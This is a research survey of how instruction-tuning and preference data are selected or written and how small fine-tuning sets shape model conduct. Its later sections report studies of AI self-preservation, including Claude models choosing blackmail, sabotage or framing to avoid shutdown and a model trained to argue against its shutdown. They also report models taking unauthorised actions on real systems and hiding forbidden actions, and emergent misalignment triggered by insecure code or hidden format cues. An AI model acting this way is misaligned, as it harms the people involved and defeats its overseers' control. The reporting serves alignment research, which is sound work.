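Papers on selection often report that a chosen subset matches or beats the full pool, but this is weak evidence for the selection rule because a random subset can do the same. In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026), 10,000 random examples beat the full pools of 52,000 to 100,000 on all three datasets with one model and came within 1.6 points of them with the other model.

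Xia and colleagues compared six selection rules with random choice on two large pools, OpenHermes 2.5 (a million examples) and the English part of WildChat (440,000). They used each rule to choose 10,000 examples. The table gives average scores for four of the rules, and for selection by length, on tests of reasoning, maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following.

| Training data | OpenHermes, Qwen2 7B | OpenHermes, Llama 3 8B | WildChat, Qwen2 7B | WildChat, Llama 3 8B |
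|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 52.9 | 43.2 | 52.9 | 43.2 |
| Five random samples, worst to best | 57.0–59.3 | 51.6–54.0 | 58.5–59.6 | 52.8–54.4 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| LESS | 55.5 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| DiverseEvol | 59.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
| ZIP | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
| Length, within clusters | 58.2 | 56.2 | 58.6 | 55.5 |
| Full pool | 59.7 | 57.2 | 61.7 | 54.6 |

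On average, the random samples produced 70% to 89% of the full pool's improvement with only 1% to 2% of its examples. None of the six rules was significantly better than random choice. ZIP beat all five random samples on WildChat, but by less than a point, and it took about a week to select 50,000 examples.

The test put LESS at a disadvantage because its target was 1,000 random examples from the pool, which gave it no particular task to select for. Xia and colleagues also concluded that diversity matters more than quality, because several of the quality-based rules improved when they were used to pick the best examples within each cluster. But on OpenHermes, none of these improved versions beat the average random sample, so spreading the selection across clusters mostly undid harm that the rules had caused.

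The random samples differed by up to 2.4 points, so a rule can appear to work just because it was compared with a poor sample. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) found the same problem in reinforcement learning when it compared eight ways of selecting or weighting prompts with uniform sampling. One selection rule led after three training runs but fell below uniform sampling after 12, and none of the eight had a reliable advantage.

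### When selection pays

Selection can work well when the developer knows which task matters and the pool contains little data for it. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks from a pool of 5.8 million, most of which came from two sources. The selection rule RDS+ averaged 50.5, compared with about 41 for random samples. It scored 33.9 on school maths, where random samples scored 17.4, but gained less than a point on general knowledge. Several other rules, including IFD, did worse than random choice, and their results got worse as the pool grew.

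For a general assistant the gain was smaller. When Ivison and colleagues selected 326,000 examples for all seven tasks together, RDS+ scored 50.9, compared with 49.5 for a mixture chosen by people and 47.5 for a random sample balanced across sources. The full pool, with 18 times as many examples, scored about the same as RDS+. On a newer pool, with Llama 3.1 8B, RDS+ beat random selection by only 1.4 points.

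These results also relied on target examples that resembled the tests. When Ivison and colleagues used prompts from a different benchmark as the target, RDS+ did almost as well on the first pool but scored 67.3 on the newer one, against 74.7 for balanced random selection. Selecting examples with a poor description of the target can therefore give worse results than selecting without one.

Scoring millions of examples takes computing time that could go into training on a larger random sample. When Ivison and colleagues counted this time, they found RDS+ worthwhile only for selecting about 326,000 examples or more. A team that needs a few hundred can rarely justify the computing time unless it can reuse the scores or relevant examples are too rare to find by hand.

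Later work has not found a selection method that works best in every setting. Nayak and colleagues selected sets of 500 to 10,000 examples and found that LESS did best on three of five tasks with one pool, mostly at the smaller sizes. With a second pool, RDS+ and a similar method matched or beat it. As the sets grew, random samples often did as well as selected ones, and on some tasks even the best selection didn't improve on the untrained model.

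Papers still report gains from new selection rules. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) selected 70,000 of two million examples, and training on them beat training on the full pool by 0.7 points. *H-MSAE* (2026) beat both random selection and the full pool with 50,000 of 939,000 examples, but its advantage was larger in judged comparisons than on objective tests. Both papers tested their own rules.

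### Selecting preference pairs

The case for selection is stronger with preference pairs, because many have wrong or doubtful labels. Suppose one answer's reward is higher by 3, and so should win 95% of comparisons. If random errors flip a fifth of the labels, it wins only 77%, and a model fitted to those labels will estimate the difference at about 1.2. Noise pulls the learned parameters towards zero, which would be the best fit if the labels were entirely random. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) call this effect parameter shrinkage in *Less is More*.

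DPO adds to the problem by giving more weight to pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels. Once the model has learned a preference correctly, a mislabelled pair weakens it more than a correct pair strengthens it.

Deng and colleagues therefore keep pairs in which the preferred answer leads by a wide margin, since a small error is unlikely to have reversed those labels. Their method, BeeS, computes the margin in two ways. One is the difference between the scores that an existing reward model gives the two answers. The other is the margin from the DPO loss, which they compute with a small model before and after training it on 2,000 random pairs. BeeS caps extreme values, rescales each margin to a number between 0 and 1, and treats it as the probability that the label is right. It combines the two probabilities as

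p = p₁p₂ / ( p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) )

Two values of 0.9 combine to give 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.69, so a pair ranks highly only if neither source gives it a low value.

They used BeeS to choose 6,000 pairs, about 10% of UltraFeedback, for DPO on two versions of Llama 3 8B. They repeated the test on a variant of the dataset whose answers came from Llama 3. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

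| Dataset and starting model | Before DPO | 6,000 random pairs | 6,000 pairs from BeeS | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, base model after SFT | 9.6% | 12.3% | 19.5% | 17.3% |
| UltraFeedback, Instruct model | 22.9% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama answers, base model after SFT | 9.6% | 11.6% | 21.7% | 19.9% |
| Llama answers, Instruct model | 22.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% | 32.3% |

After correcting for answer length, training on the pairs BeeS selected beat training on the full dataset by 1.4 to 4.1 points, and beat training on random pairs by much more. Without the correction, the gains over the full dataset were about 4 points in every comparison, so some of the improvement came from longer answers. The gain also varied by model and was 8 points for Mistral 7B but only 0.2 for Qwen 2.5 14B.

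Choosing pairs by only one of the two margins could do worse than choosing them at random. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, 2,000 pairs chosen by the DPO margin alone gave a win rate of 31%, compared with 47% for random pairs and 83% for BeeS. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, BeeS scored 90%, compared with 92% for the full set.

Cutting the dataset this way saves training time but not labelling. All of UltraFeedback's answers had already been collected and scored, and the external reward model had been trained on preference data of its own. A developer who starts with no preference data can't get the same result by collecting 6,000 pairs.

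### Writing a few hundred examples

Before writing any answers, a team that builds its own set can list the situations the assistant will face and write prompts for each, so that common requests don't take up the whole set. This may improve scores on general tests only modestly. When Zhao and colleagues took the longest answers from each source in OpenHermes instead of from the pool as a whole, Llama 2 7B's MT-Bench score rose from 4.18 to 4.31 out of 10.

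The evidence for a consistent style is more direct. Li, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, kept the prompts the same and varied the answers. Some answers were written by people, some were GPT-3.5 Turbo's rewordings of those, and some were written entirely by a model. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on LIMA prompts and CodeLlama 7B on coding questions from Stack Exchange.

| Answers used for training | General questions, length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 | Coding problems solved at the first attempt |
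|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.9% | 26.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo's rewordings | 3.6% | 29.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo's own | 5.7% | 31.0% |
| Llama 2 13B's own | 6.2% | 26.4% |

GPT-4 had rated the human and GPT-3.5 Turbo answers about equally good, so Li and colleagues credit the improvement to consistency. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers varied less in wording and layout, and their content was more predictable. A Llama chat model judged the general questions and may have favoured a chatbot's style, but the coding tests used no judge and showed a similar gain. But consistency did not make up for poor content. Training on Llama 2 13B's coding answers, which had very low quality ratings, brought no improvement over training on the human ones.

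A team can get some of this consistency by agreeing on a tone and layout and having one editor revise every answer. It's less clear that the content should be predictable, because if the team wants the model to do something it wouldn't do by default, the most useful answers will be ones it was unlikely to produce.

Rare cases need separate attention. If a situation makes up one in 1,000 examples in a pool, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of missing it. Missing it would hardly change the average test score, since the tests probably leave it out too. Selecting examples by grade or similarity can make this omission more likely if the unusual examples score badly.

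A team that knows about such a case can write examples of it, as LIMA's researchers did for conversations and formatting demands. The number needed depends on the case. A handful of examples worked less well for LIMA on malicious requests, so the team should also test each rare case with its own prompts, kept out of the training set.

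## Does a small set teach conduct beyond the situations it shows?

A team can write examples for every situation it thinks of, but users will bring others. PALMS and LIMA both improved a model's answers to new questions, though most of the test questions had the same format as the training prompts. Developers also want a model that behaves well in chats to behave well in very different work, such as reading a company's email and running commands for hours. In 2026, several groups tested whether training examples can achieve this.

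### Examples close to the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct harmful behaviour in Claude 4, its main model family in 2025. In one fictional test, the model works as an organisation's agent and reads emails showing that a man named Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. It can accept the shutdown or blackmail him. A second, similar test gives the model a chance to sabotage research, and a third gives it a chance to frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the harmful action 22% of the time on average across the three tests.

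Anthropic had trained these models with RLHF, but nearly all the safety data came from ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on its pretraining text, which includes many stories about badly behaved AIs. As evidence, they report that Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in the sabotage test when they gave the AI a name other than Claude. Part of its safety training therefore seems to have applied only to the character with that name.

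They first tried training on situations like those in the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of them and used a model judge to pick about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation. SFT on these 30 million tokens reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. One likely reason is that the transcripts were Claude's own unprompted answers. Sonnet 4 already resisted most of the time, so SFT had little to change.

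They also tried picking transcripts by their scores from the preference model Anthropic used as the reward model in RLHF. This worked even worse than the judge. They suggest that the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging proper conduct in this setting. That is plausible, because a reward model is accurate only on answers like those in its training pairs, while the judge had explicit instructions about what to look for. The result shows a weakness in one preference model, but it is little evidence of what new preference pairs about these situations could have achieved.

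The researchers made more progress by changing the answers. They added an instruction to the prompt while generating them, then deleted it before training so that the model would learn to answer that way without being told to. The most effective instruction described an assistant that thinks carefully about the role of AI agents, opposes deception, objects openly to unjust rules and leaves the final decision to people. In one transcript generated without the instruction, the model spent most of its analysis on boat repairs and a rival system's faults, then ruled out sabotage in one sentence. In one generated with it, the model listed its ethical obligations, called its performance measure inadequate and looked for a proper channel to challenge the measure.

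| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, assistant resists | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with reasoning about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with reasoning about ethics | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The assistant did the right thing in every set, so the difference must come from the rest of the text.

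### Advice to users who face a dilemma

A low score on situations so close to the training data may show only that the model has learned to recognise them. Kutasov and colleagues therefore designed the set in the last row so that the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In each case, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight.

In one randomly chosen example, staff at a power grid must approve any defensive measure that affects more than 10% of network capacity. Attacks now move faster than the staff can respond, so a security architect asks Claude how far to raise the threshold. Claude declines to name a number because the decision belongs to people who know the grid and can weigh the risks. It suggests automating the measures that are easiest to reverse and speeding up approval for the rest.

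The researchers made the set in six steps:

1. Split Anthropic's constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
3. Have Claude Sonnet 4 draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review and improve the prompt, for example by making the user sound more like a real person.
5. Generate an answer, with a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
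6. Show Claude the whole exchange beside the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

A model trained on three million tokens of this advice did as well on the tests as one trained on 85 million tokens of examples similar to the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of misconduct.

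The final rewrite mattered most. Without it, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Without step 4 it was 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Claude had been instructed to follow the constitution even when writing the unrevised answers, so the instruction did little by itself. The experiment doesn't show whether the rewrite helped by improving the reasons, changing the recommendations or simply making the prose more careful.

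Whether this set counts as small depends on the measure. At three million tokens, it is four times the size of LIMA. The random example is about 850 words long, and if that is typical, the set has two or three thousand examples. Claude wrote all of them. The human work went into the constitution, the guidance for each step and the many versions of the data that the researchers tried.

The comparison with the larger set is also imperfect. The examples close to the tests were never rewritten against the constitution, so the two sets differ in how Claude produced the answers as well as in their subject. The advice was also closer to the tests than its format implies. The researchers started the pipeline with a summary of the fault they wanted to correct, which was a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests. The power-grid example is also about human control of automated systems.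 Because the researchers tried many datasets while watching the same three tests, the best dataset's scores on those tests are probably inflated. The wider audit is better evidence that the conduct carried over.

Kutasov and colleagues compared demonstration sets with each other and didn't train any model on new preference pairs, so their results can't show that demonstrations carry over better than preferences. They mention that reinforcement learning on the same prompts, with suitable rewards, had similar effects.

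Anthropic's released models fit the pattern. The company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the tests, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model trained with the newer methods. This comparison is looser because the two models also differ in many other ways.

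Even superficial variety in the training prompts can help. In a reinforcement learning experiment, the researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat prompts. The model never needed the tools, yet it improved somewhat faster on the three tests.

### Does the stated reason make the difference?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model must learn why an action is right, because demonstrations of the action alone are often not enough. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) tests this idea on a much simpler habit, putting the final answer in a box, as is common in mathematical text. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 150 school maths problems whose solutions all ended with a boxed answer. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as gifts, food and technical problems, and counted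 how often it boxed its answer. In some versions, they put the same extra sentence at the start of every training answer.

| Sentence added to every training answer | Non-maths answers in a box |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| A statement that the model always puts in full effort | 44.5% |
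| Other irrelevant sentences | 21.5% to 24.7% |

Without an added sentence, the model treated boxing as something to do in maths, but with the statement about boxing, it boxed nearly everything. The model probably learns to write the sentence and then acts consistently with it. Even when the researchers left the boxed answers out of the loss, so that training never directly rewarded the box, the model boxed 97.4% of its non-maths answers.

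The 62.5% figure complicates this explanation. A sentence about a larger set of problems has nothing to do with boxes, yet it produced about three fifths of the gain. The researchers aren't sure why, but they suspect the sentence leads the model to treat any question as an exercise with a formatted answer. That can't fully explain the gain, because every irrelevant sentence at least doubled the rate. Some of the gain may come from having any fixed opening, if the model learns that answers that begin this way end in a box.

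The content of the sentence still matters, since the statement about boxing added another 32 points. The statement's position seems to matter less. When a paraphrase of it appeared at different points in the answer, a newer model of the same size boxed 95.6% of its non-maths answers, although it had five times as many examples. But the statement is a policy without a reason, so the experiment only loosely imitates what Anthropic did.

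It does show that a set with reasons can outperform one without them partly because of something other than the reasons. To rule this out for Claude, someone would have to train it on answers with equally long and careful reflection about something irrelevant. Kutasov and colleagues report no such control.

Two richer versions of the experiment have weaker controls. In one, de la Fuente and Conmy trained a model on 2,500 answers that took animal suffering into account. For comparison, they rewrote the answers to recommend the same actions on practical grounds. For example, both answers to a question about killing a harmless spider recommend moving it outdoors, the original because the spider may be able to suffer and the rewritten one because moving it avoids a mess. The model trained on the originals showed more concern for animals in new situations. But the judge scored expressions of concern,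 and the rewritten answers contained none, so the comparison doesn't separate learning a behaviour from learning the reason for it.

The other version trained a model to argue against its own shutdown. Training on answers that spelled out the model's stake in continuing had the strongest effect in 36 new scenarios. The comparison answers removed the first-person stake but kept many of the arguments for leaving the system running, so this too was a comparison between different kinds of reasons.

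### Teaching the reasons through documents

A developer can also explain its principles outside any conversation. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a model trains on articles, stories and other texts that another model wrote about how an AI behaves. These texts have no user or assistant turns, and the model trains on them as it would in pretraining.

Anthropic's version starts from the constitution. Claude lists about 100 types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divides them into several thousand subtypes. It writes several documents for each subtype, and a fresh copy of Claude revises them. A last step scores the documents against the constitution and removes those that don't fit. The instructions call for a range of tones, including criticism of the constitution, and forbid invented facts about the wider world.

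Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the format matters by turning the documents into chats. In these, a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it than those trained on the chats. The gap was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that a model has already learned to pick up facts from documents, whereas chats full of unfamiliar claims may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

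The documents also changed conduct in situations they didn't describe. A corpus of more than 300 million tokens reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. Another large corpus, with more emphasis on stories about admirable AIs, reduced it from 65% to 19%. Few of these stories were related to blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. These models started from a base model with some general chat training, so their rates can't be compared with Sonnet 4's. Still, the documents took about 100 times as many tokens as the advice.

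The models didn't fully adopt the character in the documents. They answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap.

### Identical examples, different values

A set of examples is usually consistent with more than one principle. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a model on documents beforehand can determine which principle it learns from the examples. The researchers first trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about a different constitution, or Model Spec. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One constitution explained these preferences by the value of affordable things, and the other by attachment to America.

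After identical fine-tuning, the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed these values less strongly, so the examples helped strengthen what the documents had taught. The researchers call the document stage midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.

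They also tried the method on misconduct by agents. In a test similar to Anthropic's, an email agent discovers it may be replaced and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. The constitution explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were simple chats with one question and one answer. The table shows how often each model misbehaved. The middle column is for fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning, the stronger of the two methods without documents.

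| Model | Before training | Examples with reasoning, no documents | Documents, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Models not first trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times as much fine-tuning data to match one that was. But the documents came to 41 million tokens, about 55 times the size of LIMA, so the total training data was not small. Qwen 3 also came close to zero without any documents when trained on enough examples that included reasoning.

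Li and colleagues then compared two ways of expanding a five-rule constitution: explaining the values behind each rule, or adding detailed subrules of the same total length. Both versions reduced misconduct more than the bare rules did. Qwen 2.5 misused its own safety policies to justify harm in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen 3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. This supports teaching reasons more directly than the boxing experiment does, because the subrules were as long as the explanations and also relevant.

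The same mechanism can produce unwanted conduct. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained models on 1,000 documents about an invented character named Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. After this training alone, the models showed either behaviour rarely or never. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 1,000 harmless examples of the rubber-duck style, and the models began to discourage users' friendships as well. Across three such characters and two models, the behaviour missing from the examples appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to questions designed to elicit it. It never appeared in models trained on the same examples without the documents.

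The examples had to match the character to have this effect. When Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned on a different style or interest, the unwanted behaviour appeared in at most 10% of answers. The effect could also pass through an intermediate behaviour. One set of documents paired the rubber-duck style with discouraging friendships, and another paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky. Fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone then led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of the relevant answers. A person could therefore read every example in a small set, find nothing wrong, and still not know what behaviour it would trigger in a particular model.

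### When a few examples contradict the documents

In the cheese experiment, every example was consistent with both principles, which is rarely true of real sets. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined what happens when a few examples favour the wrong principle. They invented a dispatcher's job in which the model assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter, a set of rules about crews' qualifications and whose turn it is. Others read about dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew.

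All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had read about saving money. So far, this agrees with the cheese experiment.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite principle. The charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time after this, and the money-saving model chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. If the same proportion applied to a set of 1,000, as few as 20 examples could undo what hundreds of millions of tokens had taught. The change did not show in conversation, where the charter model still knew the charter and said it preferred following rules to making a profit.

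Baines and colleagues also tested rules that appeared in the documents but not in the examples. They divided the charter into seven clauses and demonstrated only five in the examples. The models learned those five perfectly, with or without the documents. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter one. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of the two clauses with general descriptions, so some of the improvement came from those examples rather than from the stated principles.

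In a second setting, an invented version of the Python programming language, fine-tuning on four rules made models follow the other four less often. The training method also mattered in the crew task, where the documents raised one model's use of the charter by 34% when followed by SFT, but by only 8% when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

These tasks are artificial, and the researchers ran most conditions only once. The charter is an arbitrary procedure, whereas Anthropic's constitution describes honesty, care and other things that appear throughout pretraining text. A model may extend familiar values to a new case more easily than it applies a made-up rule about crew rotation. But Baines and colleagues cite similar results from OpenAI, where midtraining brought no clear gains in realistic chats and agent tasks, and its effects tended to disappear during later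 reasoning training.

### Constitutions with and without worked examples

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained models from a constitution without any written demonstrations. They wanted agents that avoid big gambles, on the theory that such an agent would accept modest pay for cooperating with people instead of taking a chance on rebellion. They defined the right amount of caution by a formula for the value of having x dollars:

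u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

Each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. A coin flip for $100 is then worth −100 × ln(0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5), or about $38. The agent should prefer a certain $40 to the coin flip, but prefer the coin flip to a certain $37.

The researchers wrote 12 constitutions that described this attitude in the first person, each with zero, two or four worked gambles. Some made statements about character, such as "I am risk-averse", and others gave procedures to follow whenever a decision involves resources. In training, the model answered open-ended questions about uncertain decisions. A frozen copy of the model, with the constitution in its prompt, gave probabilities for each token of the answer, and training moved the model's probabilities towards these. The model thus learned to behave as if the constitution were always in its prompt.

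Worked examples usually didn't help and often made results worse, especially in Google's Gemma models. Statements about character did better than procedures in all four models tested. The worked examples were part of the constitution, so their poor results don't mean that demonstrations are harmful as training data. The examples may have led the frozen copy to focus on particular sums of money.

The results also depended on the model family. All four models behaved cautiously with the constitution in the prompt. After training, the two Gemma models did nearly as well without it, while the two Qwen models improved much less.

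Dhoot and colleagues tested how well the attitude carried over by changing the format of the decision, for instance hiding it inside a larger task or replacing numerical probabilities with words. They compared their models with others trained on 1,000 demonstrations or 600 preference pairs in the original format. The best Qwen models trained on a constitution chose correctly in 90% and 95% of the changed cases, compared with 46% to 57% for those trained on the original format. With Gemma, training on the original format worked as well or better.

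The Qwen figures are for the best of 12 constitutions, so they are better than a developer would get from the first one it wrote. The larger Gemma model learned too simple a lesson and was too cautious in every borderline decision.

### Conduct outside the tests

Anthropic's later assessment of its own training is less encouraging than the results on the three fictional tests. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team helps investigate real misconduct by Claude models, including attacks on computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

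This is compatible with what Kutasov and colleagues found. Their most obvious training set barely worked, and they reached a good one only after trying many. Lindsey's statement is probably the better guide to what a new set will do by default, since it reflects experience with more models and more kinds of misconduct. The advice set shows that a few million well-chosen tokens can sometimes do much better, but not how long such gains survive further training.

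By May 2026, Anthropic had used its newer methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the three fictional tests of blackmail and similar misconduct. In July and August, reports emerged that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a failure of operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, so ordinary users would not have faced quite the same risk. But the three fictional tests contain no security evaluations, so a model could pass them all and still break into a real system while trying to complete a security evaluation.

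## What are the side effects of training on a small set, and do its effects last?

Training on a few thousand examples can change a model's behaviour in ways that none of the examples demonstrate. The PALMS examples removed some offensive associations from GPT-3 but introduced new ones. Researchers have since found much larger side effects. They have also found that later training can erase the behaviour a set was meant to teach.

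### Harmful answers from a narrow training set

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant's code had security flaws. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the assistant didn't warn them. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). This is called emergent misalignment.

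The model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight questions and 6% on 48 others. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight afterwards to showcase interesting behaviour but had registered the 48 in advance. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to how often the problem appears.

Betley and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on two control sets. One had the same prompts with secure code. The other had the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither set made the model broadly misaligned, so the insecure code can't be the whole cause. The effect also seems to depend on what supplying such code unasked implies about the assistant.

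Six thousand examples is six times as many as LIMA used, but far fewer can have a similar effect. Betley and colleagues later trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 personal questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Each answer was harmless by itself. All 90 questions asked for replies in an unusual format. When later questions asked for that format, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of general questions. It behaved normally when the format wasn't requested.

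In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 bad answers in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on any of these sets misaligned GPT-4o more than training on insecure code did. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and they are harder to spot when checking a set by eye.

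Even odd but harmless training data can cause some misalignment. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, found misalignment in 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) after training on unusual aesthetic preferences. The rate was 4.5% after training on scatological preferences. Another group had reported 4.0% after training on insecure code.

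### Why some models are affected and others are not

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, to separate the effect of the flaws from that of fine-tuning in general. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both runs. Three others did in one.

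Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear link with size. They trained eight open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misconduct, including deception and discrimination. They measured each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

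If a model misbehaves 20% of the time before training and 60% after, Δ is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The average Δ was 0.57 for Ministral 3 14B, 0.31 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.22 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.001 for Qwen 3.8 27B.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Domingues and colleagues tested only models smaller than the two that Schreiber and Goldstein found reliably susceptible. On the eight original questions, insecure code had an average effect of about zero in these models too, and other datasets caused most of the misalignment. The extreme scores are also doubtful. Ministral lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. The Qwen model has an unusual architecture, and the parameters that the researchers added and trained may have had little effect on it.

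The contrast with the educational control doesn't hold in every model either. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the same code with an educational purpose.

### Explanations for the spread

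The cheese experiment showed that a model can learn different principles from the same examples. Examples of insecure code are consistent with a narrow rule about code, but also with a careless or malicious assistant. Raising the probability of such a character lowers the SFT loss on every example.

Wang and colleagues found evidence for this in GPT-4o's internal state. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the state into many features, to look for features that had become more active after training on bad data. The most influential one responded strongly to quotes from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned versions suppressed them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same with four open models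 and found that adding a single feature could raise misalignment to as much as 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before the bad training begins. He had the Qwen model read identical answers after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and recorded how its internal state differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing this shared component throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random component of the same size changed nothing. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so there may have been no bad behaviour to spread.

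Schreiber and Goldstein put more weight on the length of training. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the models had first learned an average of 93% of the coding task. One DeepSeek run had already learned 93% of the task at step 8 of 40 and was still safe. They suggest stopping early, which is also simple to do with a small set. However, their models went through the data only once, and developers often make many passes over small sets. Their finding is about when misalignment appears, so it is compatible with the idea of a malicious character.

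### How much bad data it takes, and how much good data reverses it

Wang and colleagues mixed right and wrong answers in sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it took 75%. If the health figure also applied to a set of 1,000, 250 bad answers would be enough, and one careless contributor could supply them. SFT cannot distinguish the intended lesson from a repeated error, so a small set that can change a model with little effort can also damage it.

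Mixing good data with harmful data can make the damage harder to find. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chats. Even with 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions. The rate rose to 25% when they asked it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the insecure examples. With only 20% insecure code, the rate in that format was still 22.3%. They also trained a model on recipes, a fifth of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest normal. It behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

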